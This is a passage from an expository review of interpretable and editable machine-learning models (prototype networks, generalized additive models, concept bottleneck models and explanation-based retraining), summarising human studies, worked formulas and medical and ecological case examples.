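In the survey afterwards, teachers preferred iBCM and said it had helped them more in exploring the full range of programs. They didn't report a significant increase in productivity (p = 0.09) or in the number of different types of program they had seen (p = 0.35). Kim had asked them to write down every approach they discovered, but her results cover only the survey and their comments, so it's unclear whether they found more with iBCM. One teacher said the version with ready-made groupings gave "fewer insights" but more certainty about them. Another said it forced them to read the code instead of skimming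 it, so easier exploration may mean less careful reading.

Both versions of BCM need people to stop and look at groups, but the thesis also includes a model that gathers knowledge from work people are already doing. It infers a team's final plan from an online planning chat, in scenarios such as a radioactive leak where the team has to send robots and medical crews to different rooms. The chats were short and full of rejected suggestions, so Kim's model also uses a program that checks whether a plan is possible, and gives possible plans a higher prior probability. On chats from 96 people, the model averaged 86% for including the right actions, leaving out rejected ones and putting the actions in order. Analysts first translated every message into a formal list of actions by hand, so the model didn't have to understand ordinary language.

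### Prototypes inside neural networks

BCM works with features people can name, such as ingredients, but a photograph has only pixels. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, a neural network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews ProtoPNet and the work that followed it.

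ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers describing each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the distance d between every cell and every prototype and converts it into a similarity score, which *Beyond L₂* (2026) gives as

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a distance of 3 scores 0.1. Only the best-matching cell counts for each prototype. The last layer adds up the scores with a weight for each, much like the hospital's readmission formula, except that the features are now similarities to pieces of other pictures.

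Elhadri and colleagues describe three stages of training. The network first learns the grid descriptions and prototypes together, so that parts of a photograph end up close to the prototypes of their own species and far from those of others. Each prototype then takes the exact value of the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that it corresponds to a real piece of an image. Finally, the last layer's weights adjust to the new prototypes.

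ProtoPNet, like BCM, uses its examples in the calculation instead of picking them afterwards as illustrations. Unlike BCM, it needs labelled training data and has no subspace to show which features of an example matter. A person can see that the network matched two birds' heads, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues show the same difficulty in a model of house prices, whose prototypes are patches of neighbourhoods large enough to contain several things that could affect the price. A recent variant, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture, which restores a little of what BCM's subspace provided.

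People may also judge similarity differently from the network. *HIVE* (2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. For ProtoPNet, it found no significant correlation between the network's similarity scores and people's ratings. In a task that used ProtoTree's explanations, participants scored 53.6%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid how strongly each prototype had responded, so participants weren't following the network's process. That could explain some of the poor results, but it also suggests that people may need to see the scores as well as the pictures.

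Evidence from doctors is thin and mixed. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found ProtoPNet's explanations convincing for 89% of the masses it classified as malignant but only 50% of those it classified as benign. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with help from a model that could show prototypes for attributes of the nodule. The explanations made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate when the model was right, but made mistakes more likely when it was wrong.

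### When the data contradict a correction

A user who spots a bad prototype in ProtoPNet can't easily remove it. A specialist has to change the training procedure and run it again, which may take days and may not solve the problem. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a tool for making such corrections in seconds.

Proto-RSet changes only the weights in the last layer and keeps the image layers and prototypes fixed. Many different sets of weights perform almost equally well on the training data. The tool approximates the region containing all the sets whose error stays below a chosen limit as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. To remove a prototype, the tool sets its weight to zero and picks a new model from the slice of the ellipsoid where that weight is zero. The other weights can change considerably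 to compensate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of a quite different one. If the slice is empty, the tool warns that the model can't perform well without that prototype.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this by adding coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned prototypes that responded to the squares. They asked 31 people, recruited online, to use Proto-RSet to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method based on retraining, needed 94 minutes of computing to make the same removals. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points with Proto-RSet. With ProtoPDebug it rose by an average of 0.8 points but varied widely, and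 some models became much worse.

The participants could recognise a bad prototype without knowing anything about birds, because Donnelly and colleagues had told them what to look for. Mistakes in medical models are harder to identify. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed a skin-lesion model themselves and found ten of its 21 prototypes that seemed irrelevant or redundant. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned against removing the tenth, which also seemed to rest on something irrelevant. When they repeated the removals and included the tenth despite the warning, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

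This may not be a success for the warning, though Donnelly and colleagues present it as one. Removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy on the training data, as removing asthma would have in the pneumonia records, and on any test images that share the flaw. The warning is still useful because it shows how much accuracy a correction will lose on cases like the old ones. Someone who knows how the data came about then has to decide whether to accept that loss. The messages in iBCM have the same limitation, though a very confident user can at least overrule the data about which features matter.

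### Prototype research in 2025 and 2026

Elhadri and colleagues found 53 papers on these networks at leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them on images. The number published each year grew until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. Their search method may explain part of the decline, but they also suggest that unsolved problems have slowed research. The networks take long to train and often predict less accurately than black boxes. Training the same network again can produce different prototypes, so a doctor who has learned to read one version may have to start over with the next. Researchers seldom test the networks with domain experts on real tasks because such studies take too much time and money.

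Much of the work in 2026 tries to improve the prototypes. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), they tend to cluster on the most informative region of an image, so a network may show several versions of the same beak instead of a beak, a wing and a tail. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports that earlier methods didn't directly measure this redundancy, and proposes a network structure that keeps the prototypes different. Kim had considered a related problem in 2015, when she suggested giving each BCM group several prototypes and rewarding the model for making them diverse. *OPAL* (2026) focuses on replacing ProtoPNet's complicated training with a simpler procedure.

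*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) adapts the approach to patient records, which are tabular, like the data BCM was made for. A table has no regions to cut out, so a "part" has to be a combination of features. Such a part is similar to BCM's subspace and is expressed in terms a doctor can read.

Testing has changed less. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, asked people whether a prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether its match with a new recording was convincing. Those questions can reveal a bad prototype, but unlike the recipe test, they don't require anyone to use the prototype on a new case.

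## How can experts edit a model whose parts they can read?

With Proto-RSet, a person can reject a prototype, but the program calculates how the other weights change to compensate. Some models offer finer control, because an expert can change one meaningful part and leave the rest alone. This section covers generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, and concept bottleneck models, which predict named properties of a case and then use them to predict the answer.

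### One curve for each feature

The hospital's readmission formula adds 0.2 for every decade of age, so going from 30 to 40 counts the same as going from 80 to 90. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The constant β₀ is the same for everybody. Each f_j, called a shape function, turns the value of one feature x_j into points, and Σ sums these points over all the features. The link function g puts the probability on a scale where points can be added. For yes-or-no questions this is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the formula that turned the hospital's scores into probabilities.

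Each shape function depends on a single feature, so anyone can graph it, and the graphs together make up the whole model. Many GAMs also have a few terms for pairs of features, which need a two-dimensional plot. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records was a GAM.

In practice, the software cuts a feature such as age into bins and gives each bin its own number of points, so the curve looks like a staircase. Boosting is a common way to find the heights of the steps. The algorithm starts with a flat line for every feature. It fits a very small decision tree, which can use only age, to the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It then does the same for each of the other features and repeats the whole cycle, often thousands of times. All the trees that use age add up to one staircase for age. The fraction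 is small so that the algorithm doesn't assign an effect shared by two features to one of them just because it fitted that one first.

A staircase with hundreds of steps can follow real changes in risk, but it can also follow noise and the habits of past doctors.

### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for correcting these curves with a mouse. The user selects a stretch of a curve and can then replace it with a straight line, level it with the bin at either end, make it rise steadily with as little change as possible, or set it to zero. Side panels show how the edit affects accuracy, both for all patients and for those in the selected stretch. They also list the features on which the selected patients differ most from everyone else. The program keeps a history in which users can explain their edits, and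 they can undo any edit.

A physician on the team had trained a GAM on the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The curve for body temperature was roughly U-shaped, as expected, since both fever and low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But it had a peak at about 96°F, and there was no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician drew a straight line across the peak. The risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, and the team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment to see whether medicine brought the fever down. The physician levelled the dip because it could make these children look healthier than they were.

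The team kept some odd shapes in the model's risk curves. The risk barely changed across a range of moderately fast breathing rates, and the physician kept this plateau because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without needing treatment for sepsis. The team also kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, even though those readings were probably errors, because they considered a false alarm safer than a missed case. They note that they might do the opposite in a model for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are more harmful. The edits therefore depended on value judgements as well as medical knowledge.

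The team then edited the pneumonia model, which gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because there were so few of them or because people who live that long recover well. The edit raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy over all the patients used for checking fell by only 0.0004, but the model got two more wrong among the 28 patients the edit affected. With so few patients over 100, even a very bad edit to this part of the curve would hardly change the overall accuracy.

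Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but they report no results from its use. Testing the model on old records wouldn't show whether the edits were right. The label recorded whether doctors had treated the child for sepsis, so a model that copied the doctors' mistakes would score well.

Experts can also disagree about an edit. In another test, seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The predicted chance of repayment rose as applicants' debts went from 0% to 3% of their income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because they thought people shouldn't get worse predictions for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance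 expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". In their 2022 review of the field, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues observe that methods for editing models typically assume high-quality feedback.

### What does deleting the asthma term do?

The team also deleted the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% risk of dying for a patient without asthma, which is −2.2 in log-odds. If the asthma term is −0.4, the total for the same patient with asthma is −2.6, or a risk of 6.9%. Deleting the term brings the prediction back to 10%.

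But 10% is the risk for a similar patient without asthma, not for an asthmatic patient whom the hospital sends home. If asthma would add 0.5 to the log-odds of a patient without intensive care, the asthmatic patient's risk would be 15.5%. An expert can't estimate that 0.5 from the records, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care. She could enter a positive number, but she would have to get it from other studies or her own judgement. Wang and colleagues call the deletion "conservative" for this reason, and say that further experiments would have to show whether the model needs more adjustment.

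Other features can also carry the effect the expert wanted to remove. Suppose the records list inhaler prescriptions, which most asthmatic patients have, and the trained model has a term of −0.4 for asthma and −0.3 for inhalers. After the expert deletes the asthma term, an asthmatic patient with an inhaler still gets a predicted risk of 7.6% instead of 10%.

Removing asthma from the data and training again could be worse. The algorithm would then use inhalers as a substitute for asthma, and the inhaler term might strengthen to −0.6, giving a predicted risk of 5.7%. Editing the finished model avoids this because the other curves don't change. GAM Changer also lists the features that distinguish the selected patients, which could lead the expert to the inhaler term. She would still have to decide how much of that term to remove, since some people use inhalers for other illnesses.

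### Choosing from many good models

An expert who redraws a curve can move the model further from the data than she meant to. Alternatively, the algorithm can find many good models and the expert can choose one. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often predict equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four accounts of the same murder disagree. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. Proto-RSet chooses its replacement models from such a set.

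*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven types of model on credit records. Their accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%, but they relied on different features. Boosted trees depended most on an external risk estimate, while logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit people were using. A decision tree with just seven endpoints reached about 72%.

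Rudin and colleagues argue that producing a single model causes an "interaction bottleneck". Each time an expert finds a flaw, a specialist has to train another model, as happened with the biochemists' protein groups. If a set of models already exists, the expert can search it herself.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this for GAMs in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. Their set contains every combination of step heights whose loss, a measure of error plus penalties for complexity, stays below a limit such as 1% above the best. Like Proto-RSet, their method approximates the set as an ellipsoid. When a user draws the curve she wants, the program looks for the closest model inside the ellipsoid:

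minimise ‖ω − ω_req‖² subject to (ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω lists the step heights of the model the program seeks, ω_req lists the heights the user asked for, ω_c is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q gives its shape. In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. Zhong and colleagues requested a curve without the jump, but it lay outside the ellipsoid. In 0.0024 seconds, the program found the closest model inside it, which still had a small jump. Staying inside the ellipsoid keeps the model accurate but may frustrate the user. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles of good design, because people may stop interacting with a system that disregards what they tell it.

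Experts can also use the set to judge whether a sudden change in a curve is real. In a model of intensive-care patients, the curve for a measure of lung function dropped sharply in one bin. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the set and found that 7,012 had the drop, while in some of the others the curve jumped upwards there. Only about 0.01% of the data fell in that bin, so the curve's shape there could vary between models without reducing their accuracy.

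Decision trees are harder to search this way, because each tree has its own structure. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that arranges them in rings by the features they test. Its example has 1,365 trees that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, each with a loss at most 5% above the best tree's. More than half test prior crimes first, and all of them use that feature. In a hypothetical scenario, a data scientist filters out every tree that uses age or sex, then picks one of the remaining 33 because it is accurate and simple enough to memorise. The caution about inhalers applies here too. Older defendants have had more time to build up a record, so a tree that uses prior crimes can still treat age groups differently.

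The scenarios show what TimberTrek can do, but they involve no real users. Zhong and colleagues didn't test their method on people either, so neither paper shows that experts choose better models this way. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that finding the sets still takes immense amounts of memory and computing time, even for small decision trees. Their approximate method uses orders of magnitude fewer computing resources and regularly finds almost the whole set.

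A Rashomon set can't protect against flaws in the records, because every model in it has to fit those records. If a large share of pneumonia patients had asthma, every model in the set might include the misleading asthma effect. If very few had asthma, the models' asthma terms would vary widely, and the expert would have little guidance on which model to choose.

The expert's choice of model also affects patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that some patients would get a different prediction from another model that is just as good. For them, the choice of model is effectively arbitrary, and the paper discusses what informed consent means in that situation. A hospital could run several of the models and have a doctor review the patients who get conflicting predictions.

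### Predicting through named concepts

An expert can edit a GAM because its features have meanings. The pixels of an X-ray don't, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper that Kim co-wrote, proposed predicting in two stages:

x → c → y

First, a neural network g turns the image x into scores c, one for each concept, such as "bone spurs" for a knee or "wing colour" for a bird. Then a simpler model f predicts the answer y from those scores alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks at grading arthritis from knee X-rays and at recognising bird species.

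Training needs images with labels for both the concepts and the answer. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees the scores that g produces. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

A small λ lets the network give up some accuracy on the concepts to get a better answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used a λ of 1 for knees but only 0.01 for birds. The training method made little difference to how well the networks recognised concepts. Koh and colleagues report an average concept error on birds of 3.4% for independent and sequential training, and 3.1% for joint training.

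The purpose of the design is to allow interventions, in which a person replaces a concept score with her own value. Here is an invented second stage that predicts severe arthritis:

score = −2 + 2.5 × (bone spurs) + 1.5 × (narrowed joint)

For one X-ray, the first stage gives 0.2 for bone spurs and 0.9 for a narrowed joint. The score is −2 + 0.5 + 1.35 = −0.15, which gives a probability of 46%. A radiologist sees a clear spur and changes the 0.2 to 1. The score becomes 1.85 and the probability rises to 86%.

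This corrects one answer without changing the model, so the network may miss a similar spur next time. But a change to a GAM's curve applies to every later patient, which increases both the benefit of a good edit and the harm of a bad one.

### Which concept to check first

A radiologist can't check every concept on every X-ray. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore limits how many concepts a person checks per case, and chooses them by how much a change in each would affect the model's answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests a different rule, similar to uncertainty sampling, that starts with the concept the network is least confident about.

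Either rule can waste the radiologist's time if she uses it alone. Suppose the knee model also has a concept for swelling, with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. The network couldn't be less certain about it, but checking it would move the total by only 0.05. When the second stage is a weighted sum, a simple formula combines the two rules. If p is the concept's score and w its weight, checking the concept will move the total by an average of

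2p(1 − p)|w|

This comes to 0.8 for bone spurs, 0.27 for the narrowed joint and 0.05 for swelling, so the radiologist should look for bone spurs first. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If the network had confidently missed the spur, scoring it at 0.01, bone spurs would come out at 0.05 and she would probably never check them.

### The cost of labels, and concepts from language models

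The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 112 concepts, so labelling every concept in every photograph would take 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues instead gave all birds of a species the same labels, which takes only 22,400. But Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind is then labelled as having a striped breast if its species has one. The network can match that label only by guessing from other clues, such as the bird's apparent species.

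Several groups have tried to reduce this burden with vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can help supply the concepts. A related approach replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written description of the image. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a text classifier reads a caption, and a person can correct its answer by editing the caption. In a test on images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one suitable concept to each caption raised accuracy on flowers from 60.6% to 72.8%, with similar gains on the other datasets. But the added concepts came from those that best indicated the correct class, so a person making the edits would already have needed to know the answer.

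*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that raised the model's score for every concept labelled as present in photographs of birds. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The changes corrected 61% of the model's mistakes (roughly 830 photographs), but even though they agreed with the labels, they also made 10% of its right answers wrong (roughly 440 photographs).

### When a score means more than its name

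One reason a correct intervention can backfire is leakage, which happens when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose some of the knee X-rays come from a surgical clinic, where most patients have severe arthritis. During joint training, the first stage might learn to score clear bone spurs at 0.99 in images from the clinic and 0.90 in images from elsewhere. The second stage can then use the difference to predict the answer. A radiologist who checks an X-ray from each group sees a spur in both and finds nothing wrong. If she changes the 0.90 to 1, the model treats that patient as if he came from the clinic.

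Leakage undermines the reason for using concepts, because the explanation looks complete even though the model also relies on other information. It is hard to avoid because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything that helps predict the answer, and training rewards the network for passing on the rest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* argues that ordinary training doesn't restrict the scores to information about their concepts. The 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used post-hoc explanations to identify which parts of an image the concept scores depended on, and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

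Independent training helps because the second stage learns from true labels of 0 or 1, so it can't learn to find hidden information in the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 also removes most of that information. Both methods can lower accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, so a hospital might have to choose between a more accurate model and one it can reliably correct.

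### When real people intervene

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting concepts at test time makes the model's answers much more accurate, but they simulated those corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. A real person may leave a wrong value alone or change a right one. When a person and the network disagree about whether a concept is present, one of them is right, so overruling the network makes the concept values more accurate only if the person is right in more than half of those disagreements. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by training a model to decide when to leave a concept to a human expert who may be wrong.

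Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to tell melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs each. The model had 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly. Seven clinicians made 93 interventions. Most of these improved the concepts' accuracy or left it unchanged, but the model's diagnoses didn't improve, apparently because it weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians would have. The clinicians' own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time with interventions and 78.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. No clinicians worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether it helped them.

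In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, improved their accuracy compared with seeing only the suggestion (p = 0.042). Of the 52 who could also change the concepts, only 23 did. They seemed to benefit when the model had deliberately been made poor, but overall they weren't significantly more accurate than those who didn't change the concepts (p = 0.195).

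Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 705 people after exclusions. One group of 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other 342 told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of help:

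| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did significantly better on both tasks than people without help, which is augmentation. The model alone scored 80%, so the last two rows also suggest synergy, but Bogani and colleagues compared the groups only with each other, not with the model. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate overall than the people who saw only the model's answer. On the email task, though, the concepts did reduce overreliance on the model. When the model was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only its answer.

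About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, compared with 79% for the group that saw only the answer, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). But the people who used the controls may have been more careful, and the answer-only group still includes its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. It still could, since extra care may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email.

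Bogani and colleagues conclude that interventions help when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to see and people use the controls. The experiments used only two tasks, which differed in both difficulty and clarity, so they can't separate the effects of those two factors.

People judging sparrows changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. If they meant all these changes as corrections, the values became more accurate overall only if the model had got more than about 13% of them wrong. For emails, people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones, which raises that threshold to 29%. People who correct a model that is usually right can therefore easily introduce more errors than they remove, particularly when the concepts are as vague as "time pressure".

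## How can feedback on an explanation retrain a neural network?

Most neural networks have no curves that an expert can redraw or named concepts that an expert can overrule. But an expert can still examine a feature attribution and object if the network relied on something irrelevant. Several methods use such objections to train the network further. They are most useful when the network gives right answers for a bad reason, because people would have noticed the problem if the answers were wrong.

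### Why more labels don't expose the fault

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, deliberately trained a faulty network. They added a small grey square to a random corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for a digit y, so it was 180 for every 3 and 80 for every 7. In the test images, the shade was random. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. On the original digits, the same kind of network had scored 98% in training and 96% in testing.

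A developer who set aside some of the training images for testing would have seen nothing wrong, because their squares followed the same pattern. Collecting more of these images wouldn't have helped either. Every new 7 comes with a square of shade 80, so a network can predict its label equally well from the digit or the square. Active learning is no better, since uncertainty sampling tends to skip images that the network already classifies confidently from the square. The labels don't include the fact, known to any person, that the corner of the picture has nothing to do with the digit.

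### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues add this fact to the loss that training minimises. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each example in a table A, where A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual prediction error, where y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term is new and penalizes the input gradient, a derivative that measures how quickly the log probabilities change when input d changes slightly. The input gradient is a simple feature attribution, because the value of a pixel with a large gradient affects the prediction. Multiplying by A restricts the penalty to the inputs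 that the person marked.

The loss doesn't reward large gradients on the relevant inputs. Ross and colleagues point out that these gradients should often be small when the network is far from changing its answer, and that nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

A model with two features shows how the penalty works. Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumonia from X-rays. Let x₁ be +1 if the lung has a shadow and −1 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be +1 if the word "portable" is printed on the image and −1 if it isn't. In the training data, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. The model is a logistic regression:

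score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Weights of (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) all give sick patients a probability of 95%. The λ₂ term penalises the even split least, because 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while 3² + 0² = 9. But the even split gives a sick patient who had an ordinary X-ray a score of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is a probability of 50%.

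Now a radiologist marks x₂ as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative for x₂ works out at (1 − 2p)w₂, where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. For each patient in the training data, the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is therefore

(1 − 2p)² × w₂² = 0.82 × 2.25 = 1.84

With weights of (3, 0), the penalty is zero. The prediction error is 0.049 per patient in both cases, so training can remove the penalty without losing accuracy on the old X-rays. The model now gives the sick patient with the ordinary X-ray a 95% probability of being sick.

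Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values on held-out data, but if that data has the same spurious feature, the network would score best with no penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which in this example happens when λ₁ is roughly 0.03. They found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but when λ₁ was far too large, the network did no better than guessing.

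Marking the squares in every training image raised the network's accuracy on the test digits to the level it had reached on the original digits. In another test, on small coloured images that fitted two different rules, marking about 5% of the images was enough to make the network switch rules. When Ross and colleagues included some marked images in every training batch, 50 marked images (0.2%) were enough.

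They also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant. The program trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another network to rely on different inputs. An expert can then choose among the resulting networks, much as she would from a Rashomon set. On the altered digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. In later rounds, some of the networks' predictions depended on the squares again.

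### Correcting one case at a time

The gradient penalty works only on models that have gradients, which excludes decision trees, for example. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, presented a procedure called CAIPI that works on any classifier. It extends active learning:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one the current model is uncertain about.
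2. The model predicts its label.
3. LIME estimates which parts of the example contributed to the prediction. (CAIPI is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.)
4. The person checks the label and the explanation. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant part, she marks that part.
5. For each marked part, the program makes a few copies of the example with the same label but with that part changed.
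6. The program adds the example and its copies to the training data, trains the model again and returns to the first step.

Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples. In the X-ray model, the counterexample for a sick patient has a shadow, no printed word, and the label "pneumonia". The evenly split weights give it a 50% probability of pneumonia and an error of 0.69, while weights of (3, 0) give 95% and 0.05. Training therefore moves the weight to the shadow, as it did with the penalty.

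The person or the program has to decide how to change the marked part. Teso and Kersting suggest a random value, some other value, or the value from another example of the same class. The last option wouldn't help with the altered digits, since every 7 has a square of the same shade. It's easy to swap a word in a document, but harder to replace the background of a photograph without making the picture look odd. Ross and colleagues list avoiding this choice as an advantage of their penalty.

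Teso and Kersting tried both methods on pictures of clothes with similar grey squares. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. The program produced counterexamples for the whole training set at once, so the test measured how well complete corrections work but not how many a person would need to make.

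### Sugar beet leaves

The best-known scientific use of these methods is a study of plant disease. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them. They took both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some that people can't see.

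The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which made the team suspicious because infected leaves are hard to tell from healthy ones and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contributed to a network's answer. For infected leaves, the map highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but farmers can't use that difference to detect disease because their crops don't grow on agar.

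A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the networks with a version of the gradient penalty. This version penalises gradients at the network's last image-processing layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, instead of at the pixels.

They had no photographs of leaves without the misleading agar, so to get a fairer test they replaced the background of the test images, first with the average colour of the training backgrounds and then with the average colour of whole training images. Each accuracy below is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing gets 50%.

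| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average whole-image colour | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network looks worse than the uncorrected one on the original images, but it does better when the agar no longer reveals the answer, and its heat maps now highlight the leaf spots. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on which artificial background replaced the agar. The strangeness of the altered images could also explain part of the uncorrected network's drop to 50%.

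The correction failed for the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried many settings, but the network still relied partly on the background. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that a colour photograph doesn't record. Marking the agar as irrelevant helps only if the network can get enough information from the rest of the image.

The biologist made one judgement about backgrounds, and the team applied it to all the images. She didn't correct the network round after round, although Schramowski and colleagues present the method as interactive. Using a single judgement was efficient, but it was possible only because the spurious feature was always outside the leaf.

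### What else can a person correct?

Marking regions of an image is only one way to give feedback on an explanation. In their review, Teso and colleagues also cover rules that summarise a whole model, concepts, and the training examples that most influenced an answer. The biologist's objection would take a different form with each:

| What she sees | What she might object to | How the program could respond |
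|---|---|---|
| Heat map of one image | The agar is highlighted | Penalise gradients there, or add counterexamples |
| Rule for the whole model | "Dark background means infected" | Retrain on data that contradict the rule, or override its outputs |
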